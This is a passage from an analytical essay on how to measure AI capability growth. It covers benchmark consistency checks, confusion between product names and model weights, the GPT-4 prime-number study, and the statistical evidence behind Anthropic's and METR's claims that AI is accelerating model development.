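In the second row, the score does not rise if one success in four attempts is enough, but it rises by 26 points if all four attempts must succeed.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the gap between occasional and consistent success with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Among 18 models, the best five answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated attempts and variants, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. Within families, the gap ranged from 7.6 points for the steadiest of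 the 18 models to 80.1 points for the least steady.

Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over six months. Some of that progress could come from how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. Choosing questions for the weaknesses of those models puts them at a disadvantage, so a new model with the same overall ability but different weaknesses would score higher.

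### Checks on a rising score

No single check covers all the alternative explanations.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions of the same kind | Memorised questions | Format learning, the learning rate, test recognition |
| A second probe in another format | Skill at one format only | Anything that raises both scores |
| A control probe that should not move | Changes in the prompt, software or scoring that affect both probes | Anything that affects only the main probe |
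| The same brief fine-tuning before every test | Unequal preparation for the task | Memorised questions, the learning rate |

Fresh questions are especially useful because the old checkpoints still exist, so a developer can write 500 questions today and give them to every checkpoint in the run. The developer should compare gains on the old and new sets rather than scores, since one set may be easier. This comparison is imprecise with only two checkpoints. If the gain on each set has a standard error of 1.6 points, the difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.3, and a leak that added 2.75 points would usually go unnoticed. Comparing slopes over 20 checkpoints is more precise. In the example at the start of this section, memorised answers added 0.2 points per interval, which is 2.4 times the standard error of the difference between two such slopes. The check can be reused only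 if the new questions stay out of the training text.

A good control probe matches the main probe as closely as possible but doesn't test the capability. To detect format learning, a developer could use multiple-choice questions so easy that the model already knew every answer at the first checkpoint. If the score on these rises from 40% to 100%, the model has learned to handle the format, and some of the rise on the main probe probably has the same cause. Once the control score reaches 100%, it can't detect further improvement in handling the format. As a control for the scaffolds, Gringras ran them on factual recall questions unrelated to safety to see whether they changed those scores too.

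Fine-tuning a copy of each checkpoint takes little compute compared with the training run. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice material, while a modern run can use trillions. Every copy needs the same examples and settings, and repeating the fine-tuning with different seeds shows how much noise it adds. The resulting scores measure what each checkpoint can do after fine-tuning rather than as saved. The examples should teach as little of the tested subject as possible, because a copy that learns the subject during fine-tuning can catch up with later checkpoints and hide real growth.

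## Growth slopes across released versions of a model

A growth slope across released versions can describe further training of one set of weights, changes to what runs behind a service that keeps its name, or differences between successive models that a company trained separately. Methods for measuring growth within a training run apply better to some of these cases than to others.

| What the line follows | What carries over from checkpoints | What does not |
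|---|---|---|
| One set of weights, trained further | Nearly everything, including slopes per token | A single slope, if the kind of training changes along the way |
| A service under one name | Paired comparisons of answers | A slope per unit of training, since outsiders can't see how much training took place |
| A company's line of models | Paired comparisons, and a trend per year | The picture of one run scattering around its own trend |

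Releases in a company's line of models differ in size, training text and fine-tuning, which pushes their scores above or below the trend. Longer tests don't reduce this scatter, just as they don't reduce checkpoint noise. A developer can save more checkpoints to estimate a slope more precisely, but the number of past releases is fixed. The slope is also measured per year, so it depends on when the company chose to release each model as well as on how good the model was.

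Product names don't reliably identify the weights that produced a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with the same weights. Only vetted partners can use Mythos 5. Fable 5 is open to everyone, but its classifiers look for topics such as cybersecurity and, in Anthropic's own apps, pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. So Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher on skills such as writing exploits. A chart of cybersecurity skill would therefore show almost no growth if its latest point were Fable 5, but a large gain if it were Mythos 5. Within two days of publishing the card, Anthropic also changed how one of the safeguards behaves without renaming Fable 5.

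### What changes besides the weights

Between two tests of a service, the developer may have changed the system prompt, the tools, the amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, or the software that runs it. Anthropic fixed most of the new models' regressions in conversations about suicide and self-harm by rewriting its app's system prompt. More reasoning doesn't always help. For example, Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a small business, at "high" effort rather than maximum. In August 2025, a routing fault at Anthropic made some of Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse, with no change to its weights, by sending requests to servers set up for much longer texts. In the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests for the model.

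Rerunning the old version with the current test setup separates changes in the setup from changes in the model. In an invented example, a tester who still has both versions and both setups runs all four combinations.

| | Last year's conditions | This year's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 60 | 66 |
| New version | 64 | 72 |

The published scores would be 60 for the old version and 72 for the new one, a gain of 12 points. If both versions were tested under this year's conditions, the new one would lead by 6 points, and under last year's conditions it would lead by 4. The rest of the gain comes from better tools or more reasoning, which help the new version slightly more than the old one. Both leads are correct, and a tester who reports only one should say which conditions it was measured under.

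Anthropic reran Claude Opus 4.6 on a small scale after its testers found a bug that limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even if they could handle a million. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, gives the new scores without the bug. Outsiders often can't retest older versions, because they lose access when the company withdraws them.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

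The best-known study of a model service that changes over time shows how easily a change in behavior can be mistaken for a loss of capability. In July 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. Accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

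Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that calls every number prime would score 100% on such a test, and one that calls every number composite would score zero, though neither can tell primes from composites. They argued that GPT-4 had mostly switched from one default answer to the other.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 composite numbers. On the balanced set, accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. A model that answers "composite" nearly every time would score about as well as the June version. The March score is well above chance. If the March version still recognised 97.6% of the primes, it must have recognised about 70% of the composites, so GPT-4 had become worse at this task under this prompt. The revised paper partly attributes the drop to the June version's weaker tendency to follow the instruction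 to work step by step. A single prompt can't show whether that version could still have done the steps.

The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code, and the grader tried to run the marks too.

Later work concentrates on detecting whether a service has changed at all. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. For 11 of the services, the distribution of answers was detectably different. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly requests a single token and compares the probabilities that the service reports. This is cheap enough to do regularly and can reveal one step of fine-tuning. Neither method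 shows whether the model got better or worse, so a tester still has to compare the two versions question by question to find out.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In April 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of whether its models were improving faster than before. It adapted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), developed by the research group Epoch AI, which uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The method can score a model that has results on only some of the benchmarks. However, few benchmarks and models link the internal results to the external ones, so AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

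Anthropic takes each model's best score across its reasoning and effort settings and keeps only the models that beat all their predecessors. It plots these scores against time, fits a line to each side of a breakpoint model, and divides the late slope by the early slope. It tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint. The ratio ranged from 1.86 with Opus 4.5, where growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, to 4.3 with Opus 4.6, where it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

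The highest ratio depends on very little data. If the late segment begins with Opus 4.6, it contains only that model and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 61 days apart. A 1-point error in the difference between their scores changes the late slope by 6 points a year. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later, with the same score, the slope would have been a third lower.

Noise can also produce a high ratio when growth is steady. Suppose a company releases nine models three months apart, their scores rise by 15 points a year, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The table shows how often the ratio would reach 1.86, with the breakpoint model included in both segments.

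| Models in the late segment | Standard error of the late slope | Chance of a ratio of 1.86 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3 points a year | 15% |
| 3 | 5.7 points a year | 4% |
| 4 | 3.6 points a year | 2% |

Anthropic published the whole range of ratios instead of choosing the most striking breakpoint. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the errors. Even the lowest ratio would be unusual if errors were this small, but with errors of 4 points, the three chances would be about 30%, 19% and 14%.

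### What the error bars leave out

To draw the error bars on its chart, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and marked the range that contained 95% of a model's scores. Two such subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the scores vary less than they would if Anthropic had drawn a fresh set of benchmarks each time. For a simple average of n benchmarks whose scores have variance V,

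variance with fresh draws of n benchmarks = V/n

variance with random 80% subsets = V/(0.8n) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.25 × V/n

The standard deviation across subsets is therefore half that across fresh draws. If 100 benchmarks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average has a standard error of 2 points, but the subsets would give 1. Subsets of 50% would give the correct standard error, as would drawing 100 benchmarks with replacement. The AECI isn't a simple average, so the factor may not be exactly two, but the published error bars are probably too short for this kind of uncertainty.

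The direct way to estimate the uncertainty of the slope ratio is to recalculate the ratio in every refit and report how much it varies. Doubling the error bars wouldn't give this uncertainty, because an easy set of benchmarks, like an easy set of questions, raises all the scores, and that shared increase partly cancels in the slopes.

Other errors would remain. According to Anthropic, most of the benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends on the few hard ones. Taking each model's best setting also favours models with more settings. If the errors are independent, the best of six equally good settings will score about 1.3 standard deviations too high on average, compared with 0.6 for the best of two. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. It found that the ratio stayed fairly stable when it removed families of benchmarks and groups of models.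 It also refitted the index at each past release date to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. The company concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross it, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic accepted that the growth slope had risen but gave four reasons for not attributing the rise to AI.

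Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the researchers involved, who said they had made the main advances without much help from AI. The company kept the details secret, so outsiders can't check this. It also pointed out that Mythos Preview could not have helped to build itself. This is a good reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but earlier models could still have contributed. Any effect of Mythos Preview would appear only in later releases.

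Staff surveyed estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold. Anthropic argued that speeding up individual tasks speeds up the whole company by less, because testing ideas at large scale also requires computing power. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major discoveries in its first weeks, but each turned out to be smaller than they had thought or of a different kind.

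The surveys are weak evidence for either side. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

The next release, Opus 4.7, seemed to support Anthropic. A line through the company's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above this line and Opus 4.7 only 1.0 point above it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributes Mythos Preview's excess to its larger size. If he is right, the chart mixes two series of models, and much of the bend comes from the jump from one to the other. In June, Anthropic again reported that Mythos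 5's capabilities in AI research were on the expected trendline.

### A jump or a steeper slope

A single jump can look for months like a lasting acceleration. Suppose growth stays at 15 points a year, but one release adds an extra 6 points. The table shows the slope from the last model before the jump to the newest model.

| Time since the last model before the jump | Total gain | Slope per year | Ratio to the old slope |
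|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 points | 51 | 3.4 |
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 27 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 21 points | 21 | 1.4 |

A ratio that falls steadily as new models arrive indicates a jump. Anthropic's ratio did not keep falling. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a ratio of 1.7 from the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card and 1.9 from a later estimate that includes unreleased models.

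The later estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 people. METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over a year, the faster growth adds about 13 points to what the old trend would have given, more than twice the amount by which Mythos Preview exceeded that trend. Drawing on more than the index, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

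This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three recent ones finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that a step at Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress, could explain the results from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

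The change may be both a jump and a steeper slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data well. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, so dprkay infers that each pair is two checkpoints of the same model. If so, the chart has fewer independent observations than plotted models.

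The choice of analysis affects the estimate about as much as statistical error does. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable choices. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

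METR also reviewed Anthropic's own description of the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". From figures in the private version of the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

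Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers must rely on METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes the reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. He agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could help other developers go faster.

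### The earlier bend across the industry

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a change in slope earlier than Anthropic's. It finds that the best score on Epoch's index, across all companies, began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also examines METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Growth in that measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. The two accelerations are six months apart, and the first is about twice as large.

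Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests for acceleration more strictly than a slope ratio does. It fits eight curves to the early part of a series, checks how well each predicts the next six months, then adds an observation and repeats the process. The curves range from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A curve that merely fits the noise in old data will predict new data badly. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

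Progress had sped up on three of its four measures (its own index, the time horizon and a combined mathematics score). Fitting separate straight lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. These models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain. The fourth measure was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fitted it best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change in slope would have been hard to detect.

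Time horizon estimates have become very uncertain for the most capable models. For one model, METR's confidence interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. At that rate, the interval spans nearly ten months of progress. If two models with intervals this wide came out four months apart, and their errors were independent, the estimated growth rate between them would have a standard error almost as large as the rate itself.

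The main cause is a shortage of tasks hard enough for the best models. In Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*, METR's Joel Becker says he is increasingly nervous about the group's published measurements, referring to an extremely wide interval for Opus 4.6. The problem persists in METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

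### From a steeper line to faster development

The industry's earlier acceleration suggests another explanation for Anthropic's. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, notes that the 2024 acceleration occurred in OpenAI's models, which led the field at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, and nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training, which produced it, may also explain Anthropic's a year later.

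METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers the figure very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. OpenAI's history weakens that argument, because its slope stayed steep after 2024 without much help from AI. METR saw internal evidence that may answer this objection, but the published index doesn't contain enough information to answer it.

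Whether a growth curve bends depends partly on the scale, because stretching the scale unevenly can create or remove a bend. Three of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills show how much the curve's shape depends on the measure.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up achieved in training a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× |
| Best score in training a simulated four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
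| Hard tests passed by a new compiler | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

On the robot and compiler tests, nearly all the progress came with Mythos Preview. The speed-up rose by about the same amount at each release, which looks like steady growth, but in proportional terms it more than doubled and then rose by half, which looks like a slowdown.

The developer also chooses the benchmarks, and most of them use tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so the index may rise faster than the models' usefulness at work. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 was unusually slow. It also lists reasons the estimate could be too low, including signs that the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts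 in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than benchmark trends imply. In OpenAI's own work, the length of task that its models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

An industry-wide trend can speed up even when no single company's trend does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Similarly, a line through the industry's best scores gets steeper when a company whose scores are rising faster takes the lead.

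A company could test for acceleration more convincingly by publishing the benchmarks, the settings and both forecast lines in advance, and then including every model it trains, released or not. With slopes of 15 and 29 points a year, the two forecasts would differ by only 3.5 points after three months, which errors of 2 to 4 points could easily hide. After a year they would differ by 14 points.
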